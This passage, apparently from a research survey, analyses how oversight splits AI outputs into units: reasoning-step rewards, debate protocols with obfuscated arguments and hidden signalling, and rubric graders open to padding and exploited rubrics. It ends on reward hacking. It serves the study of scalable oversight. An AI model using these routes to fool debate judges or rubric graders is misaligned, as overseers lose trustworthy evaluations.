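*R*<sub>form</sub> rewards correct formatting. Chen and colleagues set *α* to 0.1 and *β* to 0.5. A correct answer with fewer steps than average gets a bonus, and one with more steps gets a penalty.

A list of trigger words may miss some steps, but Chen and colleagues argue that any bias in the count applies equally to all the answers in a group. Since GRPO compares answers only within their group, the ranking should stay the same.

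This is correct if the count is wrong by the same amount in every answer, but answers can differ in style. Suppose two correct answers solve a problem in the same way and then check the solution. Answer A has two checks, each beginning with "Wait". Answer B has four, each beginning with "Let me double-check", which is not on the list. The table shows the part of the reward that depends on the number of steps.

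| How the steps are counted | Steps in A | Steps in B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 3 | 5 | 0.112 | 0.088 |
| One step missed in each answer | 2 | 4 | 0.116 | 0.084 |
| Trigger words only | 3 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.123 |

Missing one step in each answer leaves A ahead, as Chen and colleagues predict. Counting only trigger words reverses the order, and the answer with more checking gets the higher reward because of its wording. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are correct and properly formatted, only the step count distinguishes them, so even a difference of 0.046 can have a large effect on training.

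How often this happens would have to be measured. All the answers in a group come from the same model, which should limit differences in style. The method also shortened the reasoning itself, as well as removing trigger words. On MATH500, Qwen3 8B's answers shrank from 5,299 tokens to 3,485 with no change in accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed the step reward but kept the rest of the method, average length on three tests rose from 6,901 tokens to 7,941.

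These results suggest that trigger words are a useful rough measure of length, but they do not show whether counting errors cancel out. A direct test would recount the steps in the same groups of answers with a second list of trigger words and record how often the ranking changed. Differences in style are likely to matter more if a group mixes answers from several models, or if the subject has few conventional markers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on explicit markers may limit their method in such subjects.

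## Debate, where the parties choose what the judge examines

In debate, two competing AI systems decide how to split the argument and which part the judge will examine. The judge may then settle the whole question by ruling on one small claim. In fact-checking, by contrast, the decomposer normally has no stake in the verdict, and the verifier checks every claim or a sample of them.

### One path through the argument

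In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. A debater who drops one line of argument for another loses, so each debate follows a single line.

The debate about counting prime numbers was *recursive*, meaning that Alice split her answer into sub-claims, Bob contested one, and they repeated this until the judge could answer the remaining question directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. Alice submits a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns a wrong value, Alice traces through the function, and Bob contests a single call to an outside library. After they discuss the library's documentation, they disagree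 only about which version the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

If every claim splits into ten parts, three rounds of splitting produce 1,000 small claims. A fact-checking system would normally verify all of them, while a debate judge rules on one.

### Why one small verdict might settle the question

The judge's ruling on one sub-claim can stand for the whole answer if three premises hold in every round:

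1. The sub-claims imply the answer, so if the answer is false, at least one of them is false.
2. The opponent can find a false sub-claim.
3. The judge can decide the last sub-claim correctly without seeing the rest.

Bob can then trace a false answer down to a false claim at the lowest level, which the judge rejects. If the answer is true and Alice splits it into true sub-claims, Bob has no false sub-claim to pick.

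Irving and colleagues base their proposal on something close to the second premise, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds. Small failure rates compound over many rounds. Their dispute about counting prime numbers takes about twenty rounds for a range of a million. If Bob picks the false half in 90% of rounds, and one wrong pick leaves him contesting true claims from then on, he reaches a false claim in the last round of only 12% of debates.

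Their main theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters play perfectly. A judge with limited computing power can then settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes finding the winner of a Go position when the number of moves is limited. But perfect play may require far more computing power than any real debater has.

The other two premises can also fail. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could make an argument in which every claim was correct but the overall implication was misleading. The honest debater had to contest one of the claims, and so could not challenge the implication. Barnes and Christiano's remedy adds a unit to each round, the question of which answer that round's claims support. The debaters can then argue about the implication itself.

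A dishonest debater could also make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, based on which part of the argument the debate turned to. *Cross-examination* prevents this by letting Bob question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made the statement. That copy has no information about which sub-claim came next.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano could not fix one way the second premise fails. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

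Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime. A dishonest debater arguing that it has no prime factors picks a number *X* and claims that it has none below *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false. But to always say which one, an honest debater would need to be able to factor the number, which is so hard that encryption systems have relied on the difficulty.

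A more general recipe works for any false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. To defend "*A*", she picks another uncertain statement *B* and claims "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". She defends "if *A*, then *F*" in the same way with a third statement. She has now made four claims, and again exactly one is false. The number of claims doubles every round, so after seven rounds Alice has made 128 claims, of which only one is false.

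Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. The argument is unsound, even though any given step is 99% likely to be true. Checking one step at random finds the flaw 1% of the time, and Bob can do no better if he has no idea where it is.

By contrast, if an argument has 100 steps that are each independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that every step is true and the argument is sound is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

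| A 100-step argument in which | Chance that a given step is true | Chance that all steps are true |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false, in an unknown place | 99% | 0% |
| The steps are independent | 99% | 37% |
| The steps are either all true or all false | 99% | 99% |

A judge who examines one step at a time sees the same 99% in all three cases.

Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them has a flaw somewhere. To the judge, this looks the same as an obfuscated debate, in which one debater trusts a long argument and the other says it contains an error but can't locate it. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, but a judge who rejects them all will reject honest ones too. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident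 about a final claim to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

Rewarding whichever debater wins makes the problem worse. If Alice says a step is certain and Bob says it is 99% likely, the step will usually be true and Alice will look more accurate. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough for honest probabilities to score best on average. Even so, it may take about a hundred debates to expose the flaw.

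Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but they give examples rather than the rate at which judges were fooled. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it stays sound unless many steps are wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

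*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. In the main version of the protocol, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a flaw because he can test every step himself by predicting what a person would say about it. For a million-step argument, each debater does roughly a million steps of work.

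The whole argument has to exist in this form and be short enough to write down, which excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano point out that long experience can justify experts in trusting an answer even when they cannot spell out reasons that a layperson could check line by line.

Human judgments also vary, so in a second version Alice states how likely people are to agree with each step. In one example, she reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out, saying that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75%.

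How close depends on a number *K*, which measures how far small errors can spread. If each judgment's probability changes by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *Kδ*. The number of human judgments grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, so for an argument of a million steps the method saves effort only if *K* is well below 1,000.

Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol has a tolerance of 1/600 and requires roughly 20 million human judgments of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this number need not grow with the length of the argument, but a practical version would have to use far fewer judgments.

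The tolerance leaves Alice some freedom too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can win with a correct answer while slightly shifting her stated probabilities in a pattern that conveys information about an unrelated question. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This mathematical result shows that a debater who chooses among acceptable statements can influence what a judge learns without causing a wrong verdict, though it does not establish that real models do this.

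*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores a design with no opponent, in which a single system has to prove its answer to the verifier.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In their later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to recursive debate but no longer require Bob to find the false sub-claim. In *prover-estimator debate*, he only estimates how likely the sub-claims are, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong:

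1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. Alice earns a reward if these new figures imply a different probability for the original claim, in the direction she predicted.
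4. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat the process from step 2.
5. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new figures.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 1% chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate of 99% is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing. She can no longer win by relying on a flaw that neither of them can locate. Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of sub-claims because separate figures of 99% would not distinguish this argument from one whose sub-claims are independent.

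The same tactic works against some honest arguments. If a true answer depends on 100 true steps, a dishonest Bob can say that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99% probability of being true. His claim would make the answer certainly wrong, but each probability is only one percentage point too low, so Alice cannot gain much by contesting any of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's split to be *stable*. If each sub-claim's answer changes with a probability of at most *ε*, the answer to the main claim may change with a probability of at most *ρε*:

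$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

Here *z* is the list of correct answers to the sub-claims, *z′* is an altered list, and *M* is the rule that combines them. A small *ρ* means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. For 100 steps that must all be true, *ρ* is 100. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. This is the corrected definition from the July 2026 version.)

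An honest Alice can expect a positive reward if she has a stable split and can answer all its sub-claims. If every split she can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her argument even when her answer is true. Bob, however, can resist false answers without stability.

The guarantee against false answers holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. It also requires much more work from Bob for wide splits, because the bound on that work contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

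### What stability asks of a split

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Bob can object that the split is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he draws a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that could change the result, and the debate continues on that one. He doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false or estimate any probabilities.

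Their main example is a claim that holds if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. The table gives their measure of sensitivity, which is equivalent to *ρ*, for this claim and for an argument of 100 necessary steps.

| What Alice says | Fewest false sub-claims if she is wrong | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
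| 66 of the 99 papers support it | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support it | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 100 steps of an argument are true | 1 | 1% | 100 |

If the limit on sensitivity is 4, Alice can use either of the first two splits but not the last two. She may be right that exactly 50 papers support the claim, but Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

After *d* rounds, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With three rounds and a limit *ρ* of 4, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates will catch it 95% of the time. That is far fewer than the 970,299 final claims produced by splitting into 99 parts three times. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only access human judgment by asking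 questions and receiving answers. Changing the rules of debate alone therefore cannot fix the difficulty with sensitive arguments.

The proof assumes that the judge is always right about the final claim. An honest Alice then never loses, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, an honest Alice loses 5% of debates and a dishonest one may lose as few as 6.4%. Telling them apart would take thousands of debates instead of 190.

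Stability also excludes many of the questions an overseer would most want help with. A conclusion that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence, such as one from a review of drug trials, can meet the requirement, but a mathematical proof or a claim that a program has no security flaws does not if a single error would overturn the conclusion. Alice may be able to make such an argument more stable by adding overlapping evidence, such as several tests of the same part of a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate only the less precise ones.

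### Experiments with judges who see only part

Few experiments isolate the effect of the split. One of the closest is a simple test by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters competed to convince it by choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Competing parties can therefore pick very informative parts of an image. But a pixel cannot be false, so the test provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

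*Factored cognition* is the idea of dividing a mental task among people who each see only a small part of it. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested it with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with quotations, either directly or through sub-claims. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

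| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges rejected nearly all the false claims but also most of the true ones. Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data. Under three other settings, accuracy for arguments with sub-claims was 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought says its results do not establish a difference between the last two rows.

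The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because the judges in the first row had no evidence. To tell whether splitting helped or hurt, another group would have to judge the same arguments whole.

Ought analysed the mistakes made with one setting, where nine false claims passed. In eight of these cases, the judges didn't notice that some evidence was missing. One claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The quoted passages used the words "kids" and "brats", but other parts of the review showed that the activists were immature adults. The opposing expert could answer only with short quotations, and no short quotation from the review could refute the claim. The third premise failed here because the judge needed the rest of the text.

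In later experiments, judges have usually read the whole debate. Some of these experiments used a reading test called QuALITY. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the judge in this setup could see only short, verified quotations from a story that the debaters had read in full. Debate helped in several of these experiments, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weaker model the question.

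Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with three short turns each. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate did not improve it. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. The judges read both sides in full, so the study tests the effect of hearing opposing arguments, not whether one contested sub-claim can settle a question.

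*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a doubt about the third premise, and none of these experiments resolves it. Splitting a difficult research question may leave sub-questions on which experts still disagree, such as how much evidence one experiment provides about whether an AI system is scheming. The split helps only if people can judge these parts more reliably than the original question, and the paper says it is an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

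## Splitting quality into rubric criteria

A rubric divides the standard rather than the output, so the grader judges the full response against every criterion and sees each part in context. However, the choice of criteria affects how much each quality counts, and the grade leaves out any quality the rubric doesn't list.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI's health test HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Physicians wrote most of them for one conversation each. The rest come from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria covering behaviours that physicians strongly agree on.

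Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a woman who is afraid of starting insulin:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 |
| Recommends asking a healthcare provider about the dose | 4 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |
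| Invents clinical information | −8 |

A grading model judges one criterion at a time, and the score is the points earned divided by the 22 positive points available. A response that meets all four positive criteria but invents clinical information scores 14/22, or 64%. One that invents nothing but omits safety monitoring scores 15/22, or 68%.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* explains that HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. For example, a response that only invents information scores −36%. Every conversation has equal weight in the average, so five points affect it more in a short rubric than in a long one.

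The alternative is to give the grader the whole list of criteria and ask for one score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this *implicit* aggregation, because the grader decides how to weigh the criteria, and uses *explicit* aggregation for adding up separate verdicts.

### Adjusting for length

To correct for the advantage that longer responses have on HealthBench, OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much length affects the score. If *s* is the original score between 0 and 1 and *ℓ* is the length in characters, the adjusted score is:

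$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

A response of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the penalty for every 500 extra characters, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version of HealthBench | Penalty per 500 characters |
|---|---|
| Hard | 3.92 |
| Standard | 2.99 |
| Professional | 1.47 |
| Consensus | 0.20 |

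These penalties indicate how strongly each set of criteria rewards length. The effect is almost 20 times as large on the Hard version as on Consensus, perhaps partly because recent models already score about 95 on Consensus and have little room to improve.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical model KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.3 on HealthBench Hard, against 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed would score roughly 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 39.

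A model can still raise its score by writing more if the extra text meets a criterion. In the insulin example, the dose recommendation is worth 4 of 22 points, or 18%. At the standard penalty, a response could add about 3,000 characters to meet this criterion before the penalty exceeded the gain.

### How splitting a requirement changes its weight

Suppose a rubric has five criteria for accuracy and one for safety, each worth one point. Accuracy then makes up five sixths of the score, even if nobody decided that it matters five times as much as safety.

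The next table compares two responses. Response A is accurate but dangerous and fails every safety criterion. Response B is safe but fails two of the five accuracy criteria.

| Rubric | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion for accuracy, one for safety | 50% | 50% |
| Five for accuracy, one for safety | 83% | 67% |
| Five for accuracy, five for safety | 50% | 80% |

Which response wins depends on how many criteria each quality is split into. To avoid this, the rubric writer can first set a weight for each quality, then divide that weight among its criteria. If accuracy and safety should count equally, each of five accuracy criteria gets 10% and a single safety criterion gets 50%. Response A then scores 50% and Response B 80%, regardless of how many criteria the writer splits safety into.

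In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and 4% following instructions. If all criteria had equal weight, completeness would count nearly ten times as much as following instructions. The points physicians assign to each criterion can correct such imbalances, but only if the physicians consider how many criteria cover the same quality.

*WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deliberately uses unequal weights. One safety criterion adds six points if the response passes and subtracts five if it fails, while a formatting failure subtracts only one. The paper says this prevents a dangerous but well-formatted answer from scoring well. However, the scale covers 150 points, so failing that safety criterion costs only 11/150, or 7%. On points alone, an otherwise perfect answer would still score 93%, well above the 80% needed for the label "Correct". (A dangerous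 answer would probably fail other criteria too.)

### Why people give split attributes more weight

People can make the same mistake when they choose the weights themselves. Decision analysts often divide a decision, such as which job to take, into objectives and then into more specific *attributes*. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives. The objectives stayed the same, but the number of attributes describing them varied from three to six.

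People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were spelled out in more detail. This *splitting bias* appeared with several weighting methods but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's overall judgments. Weber and colleagues thought spelling out an attribute made it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) objected that the earlier experiments had averaged weights over large groups. Such averages tend towards equal weights and do not describe how any one person behaves. In a later experiment, summarised in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998), individuals' weights did change when the attributes changed.

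Pöyhönen proposed two causes for the bias. The numbers people give mainly rank attributes by importance and don't accurately measure how much more one matters than another. The weighting method then rescales those numbers to add up to one.

For example, someone comparing jobs might give pay a weight of 2 and location a weight of 1, so pay has two thirds of the total. If an analyst then splits pay into salary and bonus, the person should divide the 2 between them. If they think both still matter more than location, they may instead give each a 2, which raises pay's share to four fifths. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, the paper on that experiment, calls this failure to adjust the "unadjustment phenomenon".

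*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes a related model in which people start from equal weights and adjust them too little.

The grader also rescales rubric scores by dividing them by the total points available. A physician who replaces one 5-point criterion with two narrower 5-point criteria doubles the weight of that requirement. The older experiments do not show how often physicians or language models do this. Most of Pöyhönen's participants were students with nothing at stake in the decision, and one of the experiments found that understanding the method better could reduce the bias.

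### Counting one merit twice

Criteria can also overlap. If one criterion requires advice to consult a doctor and another requires a recommendation to seek professional follow-up, a single sentence can earn both sets of points. The advice then counts twice, even though nobody split a requirement on purpose.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, analyse how this affects a judge choosing the better of two responses. Let **w** be the criteria's weights, **μ** how well each criterion tends to identify the better response, and **Σ** the covariance of their errors. In simplified form, the chance of choosing the wrong response has this upper bound:

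$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{2\,\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}}\right)$$

More useful criteria lower the bound by increasing the numerator, while correlated errors raise it by increasing the denominator. If the criteria are equally useful, equally weighted and equally correlated, the fraction is proportional to their effective number, which follows the same formula as the effective number of judges on a panel. Ten criteria with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones.

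### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen and colleagues use this analysis to design *Recursive Rubric Decomposition* (RRD), in which a language model writes and refines the rubric for each question:

1. The model reads the question and eight sample responses, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most responses meet does little to distinguish them.
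3. The system discards new criteria that favour a weaker model's output over a stronger model's, as well as those that largely repeat existing criteria.
4. It repeats the splitting and filtering until it has rejected more than a set number of proposals, normally 15.
5. It assigns weights that take correlations between the criteria into account.

On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

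To set the weights, Shen and colleagues transform the criteria so that their scores are uncorrelated, then weight the transformed scores equally. The resulting weights on the original criteria are proportional to **Σ**<sup>−1/2</sup>**1**, where **1** is a list of ones. This reduces double counting but does not remove it. Suppose two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent. The correlated pair gets 67% of the total weight under equal weighting and 59% under the new weights, although two criteria that measure almost the same thing should arguably get about 50%.

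The weights also don't reflect importance, so a criterion about a fatal drug interaction gets no extra weight for the harm it could prevent.

Shen and colleagues tested how often a GPT-4o judge picked the response labelled as better in JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and PPE has about 10,200 pairs that people compared in ordinary chatbot use.

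| What the judge used | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| RRD, correlation-based weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The judge did worse with a poor rubric than with none, and clearly better with RRD. The clearest evidence for refining the criteria comes from PPE, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 71.2% even with equal weights. The corresponding gain on JudgeBench was 3.2 points, or about 11 pairs. RRD both splits and filters the criteria, so neither comparison isolates the effect of splitting.

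Much of the JudgeBench result depended on the sample responses. RRD normally used samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy with correlation-based weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. Gemini's answers may have helped the rubric writer include correct facts or solutions, which would help the judge no matter how finely the writer split the criteria.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the equal-weights version of RRD with newer models. Across nine sets of response pairs, RRD averaged 72.1% accuracy, against 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. But it did worse on four of the nine sets, including the safety set, where it scored 80.9% against 89.9%. The splitting effect could be one reason. If most of the new criteria described the contents of a helpful answer, a response that correctly refused a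 dangerous request would fail many of them.

### What generated rubrics leave out

If a rubric has no criterion for a serious fault, no choice of weights can make the score reflect it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The generated rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. A criterion can also be too vague. Another rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state what the definition should say, so a wrong definition passes.

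Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before anyone uses the rubric:

1. An attacking model writes a response that should meet every criterion despite having a serious defect.
2. A grader checks that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers its quality.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to detect the defect.
4. The system accepts the revision if the response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria remain intact.

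The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three rounds without an accepted revision. It raised average accuracy on the nine sets from 70.1% to 77.1%, while the best competing method reached 74.0%. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, accuracy was 71.7%. The average JudgeBench rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them. Lengthening a generated rubric, as RRD does, is therefore not the only way to improve it.

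The improvement was smaller with some other rubric writers. With GLM-5.1, for example, JudgeBench accuracy rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%. RubricArmor also relies on models to find defects, so it will miss any that neither the attacker nor the judge detects.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that the available evidence cannot answer. Its benchmark has 169 such tasks and 48 answerable ones for comparison. Each impossible task comes with documents, an honest reference answer, and a hidden *certificate* that specifies which claims the documents support.

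One question requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. But Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

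To test a rubric, Claude Opus 5 writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 grades it alongside the honest answer. Opus 5 then checks its own answer against the certificate. Qin and colleagues count the rubric as exploited if that answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

They tested eleven rubric writers on 150 tasks, and then on 45 hard ones that at least two of three reference models had failed. The table gives the share of rubrics exploited for four of the writers. The last column shows the results when they also prompted the writer to reward faithful use of the evidence.

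| Rubric writer | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks | Hard tasks, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% | Not tested |

Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on the 45 hard tasks, so a rubric can resist these attacks if its writer knows which claims the evidence supports. The extra instruction helped somewhat but left many gaps.

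The percentages depend heavily on the model that checks the certificate. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, Opus 5 found exploitation in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. Both other models flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged, which makes those cases more credible. But all three relied on the same certificates, and an audit found that some honest reference answers left out things the certificates required, so the true rate is uncertain.

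### Separate criteria, a whole list or an overall impression

The strongest reason to judge criteria separately is that anyone can check the verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that HealthBench provides 60,896 physician grades on its consensus criteria for this purpose, covering 29,511 responses. The weights are also visible, so a critic can recalculate the score with different ones. The main drawback is the added computation, since a typical HealthBench response needs about 11 separate judgments.

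A grader could match the physicians on every criterion and still give a dangerous answer the highest total score because the weights were wrong or a criterion was missing. Total scores can also vary greatly between implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% in Inspect Evals, which used GPT-4o mini to grade 250 hard conversations, but 2% in the original HealthBench paper. The different sample may explain part of the gap. Yet when Inspect Evals compared three possible graders with the physicians' grades, it found no statistically significant difference between the graders.

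A grader that sees the whole list can notice that two criteria reward the same sentence, or that missing an emergency makes the rest of the advice useless. It also makes only one judgment per response, but nobody can see exactly how it weighs the criteria, and a good first impression may influence its view of all of them. Judging each criterion separately does not fully prevent this, because raters tend to fall back on overall impressions when criteria are vague, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the two methods as training rewards, not as ways to grade a fixed set of responses.

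A judge forming an overall impression can notice faults that no criterion mentions, such as a claim that Paris is in Asia. The results from Shen and colleagues support judging this way when the only alternative is a poor rubric. GPT-4o without a rubric beat rubrics written from the question alone by about 12 points on both benchmarks, and on PPE it also beat unrefined rubrics written with sample responses. But RRD's best version beat the judge without a rubric by 18 points on JudgeBench and 7 on PPE. These figures are based on which of two responses the judge prefers, so they do not establish which method agrees best with experts about the quality of a single response.

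In a direct test, experts would give each response an overall verdict before seeing the rubric. One model would then grade the same responses in all three ways, and the researchers would compare each set of scores with the experts' verdicts. If the experts also judged each criterion separately, those judgments would help show whether disagreements came from the grader, the weights or a missing criterion.

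Overseers can also combine the methods by judging the criteria separately and then checking the response for serious faults that the rubric does not cover. If they only deducted a few points for such a fault, high scores on other criteria could still offset it, so it would be safer to send the response to a human reviewer, whatever its score.

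## Whether models learn to exploit the split

Training a model on a score built from units rewards whatever raises that score. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises while the outputs move away from what the developer wanted to measure. Saying that a model "exploits" the split can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
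|---|---|
| *Exploitable score*: a text can score higher without having better content | Poor texts from any source that receive high scores |
| *Learned exploitation*: ordinary training on the score produces such texts, although nobody asked for them | Training runs in which the score rises while an independent measure of quality falls |
| *Planned exploitation*: the model works out how an overseer will split its output and writes to suit that | Reasoning about the split, or behaviour that changes as soon as the model learns of a different split |

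The padded Marie Curie sentence shows that factual precision scores can be exploited. There is now evidence that models learn to exploit splits into claims, steps and criteria. There is almost no evidence on whether they plan to do so.

### Models taught to pad

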